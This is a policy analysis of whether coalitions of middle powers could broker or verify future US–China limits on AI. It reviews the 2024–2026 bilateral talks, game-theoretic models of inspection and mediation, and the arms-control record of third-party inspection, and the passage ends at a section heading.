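# Middle-power coalitions as neutral verifiers or brokers of US–China limits on AI

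## The proposal and the US–China talks it would serve

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2024 their governments have talked, on and off, about its dangers. Those talks may one day produce limits on what each country builds or uses. Neither government would take the other's word that it was complying, and compliance would be hard to check because an AI model is developed inside guarded buildings and is a file that anyone with access can copy. One proposal is for a coalition of smaller but technically able states to pool their computing power, testing expertise and reputation for fairness to help the two rivals reach a deal, check that they keep it, or both.

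No middle-power coalition exists to verify or broker US–China limits on AI, and the two countries have not agreed on any limits to verify. Their short diplomatic record on AI gives some idea of what they are willing to discuss and how much outside help they want.

### The basic terms

A middle power is a state that has significant technical, economic or diplomatic weight but cannot match the United States or China in AI. South Korea is an example. Its companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need, but no Korean developer trains models on the scale of the leading American laboratories.

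An AI limit is an agreed restriction on developing or using AI. It could be a required safety test before release, or a cap on compute, which means the specialised chips developers use to train and run models and the calculations those chips do. As an illustration, suppose the two governments capped any single training run at 10^26 calculations. A modern AI chip can do roughly 10^15 calculations a second, and a training run might in practice get 40% of that. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip would contribute about 3.5 × 10^21 calculations, so a developer would need about 29,000 chips to reach the cap. With a tenth as many chips, the same run would take about 1,000 days. Many proposals start with compute because a run that breaks such a cap needs many chips, a lot of electricity and a lot of time.

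Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Under the cap above, an inspector might count the chips in a data centre, read its electricity meters and compare both with the developer's record of training runs. These checks work only at sites on the inspector's list, so finding undeclared compute (chips or data centres that a party hides from inspectors) is a separate and harder problem.

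A broker is a third party that helps rivals reach or keep an agreement by hosting them, carrying messages, drafting terms or offering inducements. In 1980 and 1981, Algerian diplomats carried proposals between the United States and Iran until the two agreed on the release of the American hostages in Tehran.

A third party is perceived as neutral when each rival believes it will not favour the other or pass secrets to the other. Legal neutrality does not guarantee this. Switzerland is neutral by law, but in 2022, after it adopted the European Union's sanctions, Russia refused to let it represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow and said it no longer counted as neutral.

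### Five jobs a coalition might do

"A role for middle powers" can mean at least five jobs, and a state suited to one may be useless for another.

Hosting talks is the least demanding role for a third party. The host provides a venue, security and discretion, and does not need to learn any secrets. It is also the role the two governments seem to need least. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, with one of the two countries hosting each time. A neutral city matters more when it is politically risky for leaders to be seen visiting each other.

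Brokering terms is harder, since the broker has to know what each side would actually accept. For AI, much of the work would be defining what counts as one training run, how dangerous a test result must be before it blocks a release, and which accidents a government must report. An outsider improves such a bargain only under certain conditions, which researchers have tried to specify with formal models of mediation.

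The coalition's technical staff would run agreed tests on American and Chinese models before release, for instance to see whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and report the results to both governments. They would need access to the models, expertise in drawing out hidden abilities, and enough compute to run the tests. They would also learn where each side's models are weak, which the other side would like to know.

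Data centre inspectors would check chips, cabling and power use at sites that may also serve an army or an intelligence agency. They would need managed access, meaning rules that let inspectors into a sensitive site while shielding agreed secrets. Expertise in testing models is of limited help with this physical work, so a state could have an excellent model-testing institute and still have nobody able to tell whether a rack of chips is wired for training.

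Judging disputed evidence may be the hardest of the five. Suppose American satellites detect a large, heavily cooled building in western China that is not on any list. Washington says it is a data centre, and Beijing says it is a factory. A panel of middle powers might weigh the claims, but the best evidence would come from national technical means (a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites and signals intelligence), and the accuser might refuse to share it with anyone. The panel's finding could also end the agreement, so a state that had brokered the deal would have a reason to treat a violation leniently. This is an argument for giving the jobs of broker and judge to different states.

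### Who wants what

An American inspector in a Chinese data centre is a potential spy, as is a Chinese inspector in an American one, so people who favour a middle-power role see an opening for inspectors from states that both sides would trust enough to admit. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article on the Beijing summit of May 2026, reports that the Chinese analyst Cai Cuihong of Fudan University thinks a handful of leading countries should not settle the rules for AI among themselves, and that the Global South should have a say. However, Cai does not propose that other states check compliance.

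Others want a new international inspectorate. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, to oversee the most powerful AI efforts. UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke favourably of the idea the following month. Under this kind of institutional inspection, the inspectors would work for an international body, not a rival state. Such an agency would differ from a coalition mainly in membership, since the United States and China would presumably sit on its board and help choose its staff.

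A third group expects party-on-party inspection, in which Washington and Beijing would inspect each other. This has a strong precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases, and engineers have sketched designs for an AI equivalent. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, shares the premise behind this view. Its essay on the Beijing summit, as summarised in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, argues that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to bring the world to an effective framework, though the essay concerns governance in general.

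Some people would keep the talks away from binding limits. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His objection is that limits would make the United States lose its lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends narrow work where the two countries' interests overlap: technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, a shared vocabulary for risks, and a way to communicate about incidents. Because Xiao's objection is about what the two countries can manage at present, it leaves room for limits later.

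These camps overlap. A direct inspection treaty could still send disputed cases to a neutral panel, and an international agency could hire most of its inspectors from middle powers. The camps disagree partly about whether the two governments will ever accept a limit that needs checking, and the best evidence is what those governments have agreed to so far.

### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue* traces the nuclear understanding to the Geneva meeting and says a two-year freeze followed, in which the two sides held no formal discussion of AI risks.

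The Lima understanding was a real but thin limit on AI, and it came without any verification. Adding verification would be difficult because whether a person or a program makes the final decision on a launch depends on software and procedures inside each country's most secret systems, and a government could change them the day after an inspector left. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, regards a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems as unrealistic. Sun proposes that the two governments agree on red lines and more detailed methods of risk assessment, and that they extend the understanding to Britain, France and Russia and into UN forums. Under that plan, the other states would be parties to the understanding rather than its verifiers.

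The talks restarted with Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no details of its scope. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side, said in a television interview that the two delegations would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead over China. Before the summit, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off".

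The United States and China could more easily agree on a protocol to keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists than on a cap on their own laboratories. Both governments gain if such groups cannot get these models, so each has some reason to comply even when nobody is checking. Neither would have that reason to comply with a limit on its own development, so the argument for a verifier is strongest for that kind of limit.

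Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen. On Sunday 20 September, in Manhattan, he proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted the next day that Beijing had not said whether it accepted and that export controls on chips were not discussed. China's commerce ministry called the New York session the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, according to the state broadcaster 央视新闻 in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

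The AI talks developed within a trade negotiation, with economic officials in charge. Leaving out chip controls presumably made an early agreement easier. It would be hard to leave them out of any talks on a compute cap, because inspectors would have to count the same chips that Washington restricts.

The presidents approved the alert system during Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, establishes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, sets the next exchange for November 2026, and adds a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, summarised in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), calls it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using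 the Trump administration's preferred name for the technology. The White House stated that both sides had agreed to use that name, but the Chinese ministry's English text uses "AI" throughout.

That difference may be trivial, but the vagueness of the incident channel is a bigger problem. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, the public statements still did not settle who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel is also for notification rather than verification. Each government reports on itself, so if one kept quiet about an accident, the other would have to find out some other way.

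According to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts quoted in the report thought the incremental steps were worthwhile. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized".

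Bessent set out the American aims most fully on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command. The same report noted that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails for fear of losing the American lead. The exchange of testing methods is the agenda item closest to what a middle-power testing institute could do, though it falls far short of letting foreigners test a country's models.

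On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the mood was warm, with hand-holding and a brief hug, but that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. Xi called on the two countries to address AI security risks together and to keep the technology under human control.

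The one new result on AI came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from the same interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. These differ widely, because choosing a single target is a military decision but few people would call it a major operation. A verifier could not use the understanding until the two governments chose a version and defined "involved". According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work.

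It is unclear whether the round of the AI dialogue planned for November took place as a separate meeting, and no date, place or result has been publicly confirmed. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and a week later EconoTimes still described the talks as due. AsiaOne's account of Bessent's interview after the summit covers the presidents' understanding, chip controls and trade, but does not mention a separate session on AI. Officials may have met in the margins of the summit without announcing it, the leaders' own conversation may have served as the November exchange, or the round may have been postponed. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

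### No verified limit, and no sign of an invitation

The United States and China have no verified limits on AI. They have a dialogue, a channel for incidents with no published threshold for its use, and two understandings about human control of weapons that depend on each side's word.

There is also no public sign that either government has asked a third party to help. Neither the Chinese list of September nor Berkowitz's summary of the American fact sheet mentions one, and Bessent's November remarks describe a matter between "our two systems". Governments often approach intermediaries in private, so the lack of a public request is weak evidence about what diplomats may have tried. The pace of the September agreement is somewhat stronger evidence that a broker isn't needed, since Bessent made the proposal on a Sunday and the two presidents had accepted it by the end of that week. But an alert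 channel doesn't require anyone to stop training a model or open a building to inspection, and two governments that can agree on one without help might still fail to agree on a cap.

Apart from secrecy, Beijing might also object to outside checking because of who sets the rules. Cai, who favours reciprocal exchanges on incident reports and model evaluation, warns that China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States alone defines. Cai was writing about American rules and not stating official policy, but a coalition made up mostly of American allies, using tests that American laboratories helped to write, could face the same complaint.

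## Formal models of when a third party helps two rivals

There is no AI case to study yet, but political scientists have built mathematical models of how rivals deal with inspectors and mediators. The researcher specifies what each state wants and knows, then works out what it would do if it pursued its aims consistently. Researchers can use these models to find the conditions under which Washington and Beijing would both gain by admitting, for example, Brazilian inspectors to data centres, but not to predict whether Beijing would admit them.

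### Inspection that reveals too much

Two rivals in an arms race would both save money if they kept the same balance of power with fewer weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom make this bargain because inspectors who verify compliance also see things unrelated to the treaty, such as the layout of a base or how poorly an army is supplied. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, can't be the whole one, because a state that meant to comply could admit inspectors and prove it.

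Their model has two states. One may build up its arms, and the other, the monitor, may respond with war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. In each round the monitor either takes one of these steps or offers a settlement. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors, and then whether to arm in secret. Without inspectors, the monitor relies on national technical means and has some chance of detecting a secret build-up. Inspectors raise that chance, but they may also bring home information that would help the monitor in a war or an arms race.

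A deal must meet two requirements. The first, the transparency requirement, is that cheating must not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of the attempt. S is the value that the deal creates, which is also the most the monitor could offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the arming state would gain from a successful build-up, compared with what it would get if the deal collapsed. The discount factor δ is below 1 because states care less about the next round than about this one. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the net temptation to cheat. λ also appears on the left because a successful build-up becomes visible at once in the model. The faster a state can produce the banned item, the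 higher τ has to be.

The second, the security requirement, is that the inspectors must not learn so much that the monitor would do better by breaking the deal and using what it knows. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible without perfect detection, however strong the temptation to cheat. When inspection also reveals secrets, there may be no level of access that lets the monitor detect cheating well enough and still keeps the monitored state secure. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both states can arm, as the United States and China can.

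They test the argument on three periods. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived in them while the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the security office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. Captured recordings of his meetings show officials worrying that inspections would endanger him. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which they could not have monitored without inspectors. Britain resisted inspection partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty didn't want anyone to see the "bareness of the cupboard".

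The negotiations over intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s are the most encouraging of these cases. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials then realised they couldn't accept their own proposal, because it would let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories. The eventual treaty had narrower inspections, along with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones. The two governments had changed the procedure and had come to think the risk was smaller than they'd feared.

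Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the races, not how often this trade-off prevented a deal. They also chose the cases for variety, not at random. Still, the officials' own words in the Iraqi and British records are good evidence that the trade-off influenced decisions.

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse when the restricted item is small, quick to make, similar to civilian goods or close to other secrets. They contrast producing nuclear material, which takes a few large, slow plants, with turning it into weapons, which a state could do quickly on any of many military bases. A cap on AI training runs is more like the first case, since the runs it catches are also large and slow, while a ban on some military use of AI is more like the second. But even the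 cap has a problem that a uranium plant doesn't, because the chips that could train a forbidden model also do ordinary commercial work, and the same building may hold customers' data and a company's most valuable models.

### What an intermediary would change

Coe and Vaynman suggest in their conclusion that a third party could have whatever access it needed, on condition that it told the other side only whether the inspected state was complying. They do not model this arrangement, and they give two reasons why it might fail. A state may fear that the third party is biased and would not report cheating, or that its rival would infiltrate the inspection team, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq.

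A made-up example shows how much depends on the second fear. Suppose a deal is worth 5 units to each side, but direct inspection by the rival would leak secrets worth 8. Each side would lose 3, so there is no deal. If an intermediary inspects instead, and there is a 25% chance that the secrets still reach the rival, the expected loss is 25% of 8, or 2, which leaves each side 3 better off. The deal fails if either side puts the chance of a leak above 62.5%, because its expected loss would then exceed 5.

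Each government decides based on its own estimate of the risk, so one pessimistic government is enough to prevent a deal. If Washington thinks the risk is 25% and Beijing thinks it is 70%, Beijing expects to lose 5.6 and stays out, even if Washington is right. The risk also accumulates. If the 5 and the 8 are totals for the life of the treaty, an inspectorate with a 5% chance of a leak each year has about a 40% chance of at least one leak in ten years. Over twenty years the chance is about 64%, which is over the limit.

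As a second condition, the intermediary must catch violations often enough to deter cheating. Suppose that a state gets 5 if it complies, 15 if it cheats undetected, and nothing if it is caught. Complying is at least as good as cheating only if the chance of detection is at least two-thirds, since a one-third chance of 15 is worth 5. Leaked secrets harm the state equally whether or not it cheats, so they don't affect this comparison. The following table applies both conditions to three invented sets of rules for an intermediary's inspectors.

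| Access for the intermediary | Chance of catching a violation | Chance that secrets reach the rival | Expected loss from leaks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed sites, with long notice | 40% | 10% | 0.8 | Fails, because cheating pays |
| Listed sites, plus other sites at short notice | 75% | 25% | 2.0 | Holds |
| Any site at any time | 95% | 70% | 5.6 | Fails, because leaks cost more than the deal is worth |

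An intermediary is therefore useful if it makes a workable level of access possible where direct inspection could not, but discretion alone is not enough. A cheater would also choose the place where detection is least likely, so a 95% chance of catching a violation at listed data centres helps little if a state can train the same model on undeclared compute with a 30% chance of discovery.

Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model, but they note that more frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complied may still be punished. An inspector who reports only a verdict makes this worse. Neither side can see the evidence, so the accused can't easily challenge the verdict and its rival has to take it on trust. Whether a rival should believe a third party is the central question in the theory of mediation.

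### Who is believed about resolve

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that a biased mediator is better than a neutral one at conveying messages about resolve, meaning how willing a state is to fight if it doesn't get a concession.

In Kydd's model, one state is content with the present division of a prize, and the other may be willing to fight for more. A mediator with imperfect information about the other state's willingness to fight sends a message to the contented state, which then makes a single offer. The other state accepts or fights. The mediator can send any message without penalty, so the contented state has to consider what the mediator would gain by lying.

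Suppose that in Kydd's model the contented state holds 60% of a territory. In a war, it would have a 40% chance of winning all of it but would lose the equivalent of 30% of the territory from the fighting. It thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will fight. Even the most determined rival would accept a deal that left the state with 40%. The mediator's information, which is right 80% of the time, suggests that the rival is bluffing. If the mediator reports this, the state concedes nothing and there is a 20% chance of war. If the mediator says that the rival is ready to fight, the state gives up enough land to avoid war. A mediator who cares only about peace would always say that the rival is ready to fight, so nobody has any reason to believe it.

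A mediator who also wants the contented state to keep its land may have reason to tell the truth. An honest report leaves that state with 56% of the territory on average, against 40% after the lie. If war lowers the mediator's utility by 0.3, on a scale where the contented state values the whole territory at 1, honesty lowers it by 0.06 through the added risk of war but raises the state's expected share by 0.16. The mediator will tell the truth if it cares about that share at least 0.375 times as much as the state does. If it cared more than six times as much as the state does, it would lie in the other direction, hiding a real threat so that the state stood firm. The exact limits vary with the numbers, but Kydd proves that the lower limit is above zero whenever the message can affect the offer, so an honest mediator must favour the state it advises to some degree.

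Kydd's examples are the Falklands and Kosovo. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but the ruler didn't believe it. Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give the same warning if it were false. In 1999 a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade while Russian officials were warning that NATO might invade. Serbia regarded Russia as a friend, and it gave way. Two episodes can't prove the theory, and Serbia's decision has other explanations, including months of bombing.

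Applied to AI, this result means that if China would walk out of talks unless the United States relaxed its chip controls, Washington would be more likely to believe this from Tokyo than from a government that wanted a treaty at any price. Likewise, Beijing would want to hear about American resolve from one of its own friends. A coalition might therefore be a more useful broker if some of its members leaned each way than if all of them were indifferent. However, Kydd points out that the friends a government trusts are often the ones who know least about its rival.

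### Where the mediator's information comes from

Kydd assumes the mediator already knows something the listener doesn't. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, ask what happens if the mediator can learn only from the two rivals, as an envoy who flies between capitals usually must.

In their worked example, one state makes a demand and the other accepts it or fights. War would reduce the first state's payoff by 0.1 and the second's by either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal odds, and only the second state knows which. If the first state has a 40% chance of winning, it can demand 0.5 of the prize, which its rival will accept in either case, or 0.9, which its rival will accept only if war would reduce its payoff by 0.5. The larger demand is worth 0.6 on average, so the first state makes it, and war follows half the time.

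The second state won't prevent this by admitting that war would be costly for it, because it would then face the demand for 0.9 and keep only 0.1. By pretending that war wouldn't be costly, it would keep 0.5, so it pretends, and its rival learns nothing. The same happens if it speaks to a mediator who will pass on what it says. If the mediator won't pass it on, the second state may as well be honest, but its honesty has no effect.

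Fey and Ramsay prove that in any bargaining where each state is unsure of the other's costs and can always choose war over a settlement, the two states can reach exactly the same set of outcomes by talking directly as they can with a mediator. This holds whether the mediator is neutral or biased, and for any number of rounds of private messages. The result requires that the mediator has no information of its own, cannot check what it hears, and cannot change the rewards and penalties that the two states face.

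By this reasoning, a group of middle powers that only asked Washington and Beijing what they'd accept would add nothing to their existing dialogue. But much of what a coalition might do is outside the theorem. Fey and Ramsay explicitly exempt the monitoring of behaviour that the other side can't observe, which is what a verifier does. A mediator can also help if it has information of its own. In 1990 the American official Robert Gates went to India and Pakistan with American intelligence and the results of war games, which indicated that neither would gain from a war. A middle-power institute that had run its own tests on both countries' models could likewise give them information that neither had supplied.

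A mediator can also help by offering inducements, or by giving cover to governments that can't risk being seen talking, as Norway did for Israel and the Palestinians before the Oslo accords. *Inefficient Concessions and Mediation* (Buzard and Horne, 2024) models a third party that guarantees the delivery of promised concessions, which eases the fear that a concession will later be used against the state that made it. A government deciding whether to reveal its stock of chips would have a similar fear.

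Theorists disagree about whether a mediator who knows less than the rivals can help them. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) write in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* that, in theory, such a mediator can improve the chances of peace even without resources or enforcement power. In their experiment, volunteers were more truthful to the mediator than to each other, as predicted, but peace was no more frequent. Part of the theoretical disagreement is about what the rivals are unsure of. Fey and Ramsay model uncertainty about private costs, and they acknowledge that other researchers get different results when the uncertainty is about who would win. The United States and China face both kinds, because each must guess how much the other values its lead in AI and how capable the other's secret models are. A third party could do more to reduce uncertainty about capabilities, since it can test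 models but not a leader's determination.

### Who is believed about trustworthiness

Much of what a verifier tells each side is about whether the other is keeping its word, and has little to do with resolve. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005, a draft of an article published in 2006) addresses this problem and reaches a conclusion much more favorable to neutrality.

In this model, two states each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A state that defects while the other cooperates gets an amount known only to itself, and the state it exploits suffers a loss. A trustworthy state would get no more than 1 from exploiting the other, so it prefers to cooperate if it expects cooperation in return. An untrustworthy state would get more than 1 and always defects. Even a trustworthy state may defect if it fears being exploited. For example, a state that would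 get 0.6 from exploiting its rival and lose 1 from being exploited cooperates only if it is at least 71% sure that the rival will too. If a mediator's assurance raises its confidence from 60% to 80%, it switches from defecting to cooperating.

In Kydd's model, the mediator has imperfect information about both states, perhaps from their past behaviour, and speaks to each in private. Kydd proves that in a single round the mediator will be honest only if it would rather the deal collapse than have either state exploit the other. He calls such a mediator exploitation averse. A mediator that favours one state will tell the other that its favourite is reliable, whether or not it is, and one that cares only about reaching agreement will vouch for both states.

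In both models, a mediator who wants peace at any price is not credible. The models differ on bias. In the earlier one, a mediator must be somewhat biased towards the listener to be honest about a rival's resolve, whereas in the later one, a biased mediator cannot be honest with both sides about trustworthiness. Kydd attributes the difference to the earlier model's mediators, who either favoured one side or didn't care about the terms. None of them preferred a compromise to a win by either side, and that preference is what makes a mediator honest in the later model. The number of listeners also matters, because even in the later model a mediator who favours one state can tell that state the truth about its rival, although the rival has no reason to believe the mediator.

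The model of trustworthiness more closely fits a coalition that verifies AI limits, because a verifier that finds a country compliant is vouching for it. The ideal verifier would be a state that feared Chinese and American domination of AI about equally. Some middle powers may well feel that way, but close allies of the United States probably don't. A government so afraid of an AI catastrophe that it would do anything to preserve the treaty would also be a poor choice, because it would be tempted to overlook violations.

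Reputation can make up for some bias. A mediator that favours one side may still be honest if the favouritism isn't too strong and it expects many more assignments, all of which it would lose if a state it had vouched for defected. This is a reason to prefer a standing inspectorate to a panel that governments assemble for one dispute. But in Kydd's model everyone sees the defection in the same round, whereas a hidden training run might go unnoticed for years. The threat of dismissal is weaker if inspectors expect to retire before their mistake comes out.

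These models also cover only third parties that make claims without showing evidence. The rivals don't need to trust an inspector's motives as much if it can show both of them a result from an instrument they have examined together, such as one with an information barrier.

### Influence through certification

A newer paper, *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran 2026), argues that middle powers gain influence because nobody can fully explain how advanced AI models work. Even developers with complete access to a model often can't say why it produced a particular answer, and the available techniques for explaining an answer mostly give plausible accounts after the fact. Companies and governments also have reasons to keep their models secret. Regulators therefore rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and required disclosures, much as drug regulators approve a medicine based on clinical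 trials without knowing exactly how it works. Power then shifts from the people who understand the technology to whoever controls the procedures.

Tran then argues that if the United States and China can't credibly check each other's capabilities or promises, states with technical ability and ties to both could certify, mediate and translate between their systems. Tran calls these "technological swing states" and examines three of them, using evidence up to late 2025.

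South Korea illustrates what Tran calls delay and hedging. In 2024 it sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China while depending on the United States for its security. When Washington restricted exports of chip-making equipment, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories, which gave the companies time to adjust. But Washington could revoke the waivers, and in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might. Seoul protected its own industry with some skill, but that doesn't show that either superpower would ask it to judge the other, and its reliance on American permission might make Beijing doubt its independence.

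Singapore fits the theory better. It works with the United States, China and the European Union on separate matters without joining any camp, and industry groups have used its AI governance framework, first published in 2019, as a template. Its certificates and audit procedures help companies show that they meet several sets of international standards. But those companies have a reason to cooperate with auditors because they want customers, while a government hiding a military project has a reason to obstruct them. Singapore has had no occasion to show that it could detect such a project.

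India influences language and priorities, a role Tran calls normative intermediation. When it hosted the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi, India moved the discussion of AI towards development and inclusion, and Tran finds similar wording in later negotiations. India also belongs to American-led technology groups while speaking for many poorer countries. Those connections could help it draft terms that more than one bloc could accept, but they are not evidence that it could carry out inspections.

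Neither the United States nor China let a middle power verify its conduct for the other's benefit in any of the three cases. Tran describes the paper's network theory as a heuristic, not a formal model, and allows that the three governments may not have followed deliberate strategies. The reasoning also has a gap when applied to AI limits, because explaining a model is a different problem from finding out what a government is doing. An inspector can count chips and read electricity meters without understanding how the model reaches its answers. Tran's argument is therefore stronger for safety tests before release, where both governments would need to agree on what a passing result means, than for a cap on compute. If Singapore tested American and Chinese models itself, it would also have the independent information that Fey and Ramsay's theorem requires, but Tran describes no such arrangement.

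## The record of third-party inspection

When two states agree to limit their weapons, they nearly always inspect each other. The Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research institute at Uppsala University in Sweden, keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students spent two days searching it for lessons about AI. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) counts 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time and an institution did the inspecting 4.9% of the time. In multilateral treaties, institutions did the inspecting 47.4% of the time.

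### What the count can and can't show

The percentages come from small numbers. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, another product of the same event, found that 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms were party-on-party, which leaves three exceptions. Of the 38 multilateral mechanisms, 20 were party-on-party, 10 used a body that the treaty had created, and 8 borrowed inspectors from an existing body. (They count 31 agreements rather than 33, but their figures for mechanisms match.)

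Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain the gap partly by the difficulty of organising mutual inspection in a large group. If every member of a treaty inspected every other, n members would need n(n − 1) sets of inspections. That is 90 for ten members and about 37,000 for the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A US–China treaty would need only two, so this reason for using outside inspectors would not apply. But they also argue that a rival can less easily dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated, and that reason would still apply.

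The count is weak evidence about whether two rivals would have done better with a third party, because it includes only treaties that governments signed. It omits deals that collapsed because neither side would accept the other's inspectors, and an intermediary might have saved those deals. The 61 bilateral mechanisms also represent fewer than 61 independent decisions, because one treaty can contain several mechanisms and the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) signed many of the treaties.

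The database also records what inspectors may do, whether or not they have done it. Institutions hold 9 of the 13 rights to carry out challenge inspections, in which inspectors investigate one member's accusation against another. This gives only some support for using outside inspectors in the most hostile situations, because states tend not to use these rights against a country with a powerful patron, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out. Under a US–China agreement, the accused would itself be a great power. No member requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

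Neither team names the three bilateral exceptions. Three agreements from the period fit the description, though the database may count others.

Argentina and Brazil founded a joint agency, ABACC, in 1991 to check each other's nuclear programmes. Although the agency has its own name and headquarters, *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) describes something close to party-on-party inspection, in which engineers from each country inspect the other's sites. Most have ordinary jobs in the nuclear industry and are recommended by their national nuclear commissions. The agency covers 77 sites on about $5 million a year, and it carried out 114 inspections in 2020. Its directors told Dunlap that trust developed first among technicians, who had been meeting since the 1970s, and then spread to political leaders. American and Chinese AI engineers have no comparable programme of official visits to build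 on.

The second candidate is an agreement in which the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium. The US State Department's *2000 Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement as amended by the 2010 Protocol* (2010) gives each country the right to inspect the other. It also requires both to begin consultations with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and allows the agency's checks to replace their own if both agree in writing. Of the three candidates, this comes closest to an outside body inspecting two great powers on equal terms, but the two countries still kept their own inspections as the default. Russia suspended the agreement in 2016 and demanded sanctions relief and a rollback of NATO's expansion, and its lower house voted to leave in October 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Moves to Formally Exit Landmark U.S.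 Plutonium Disposal Pact* (2025).

The third is the 1994 deal with the United States in which North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme. IAEA inspectors, who had nothing to inspect on the American side, monitored the frozen reactor until North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002.

### Rivals at each other's factory gates

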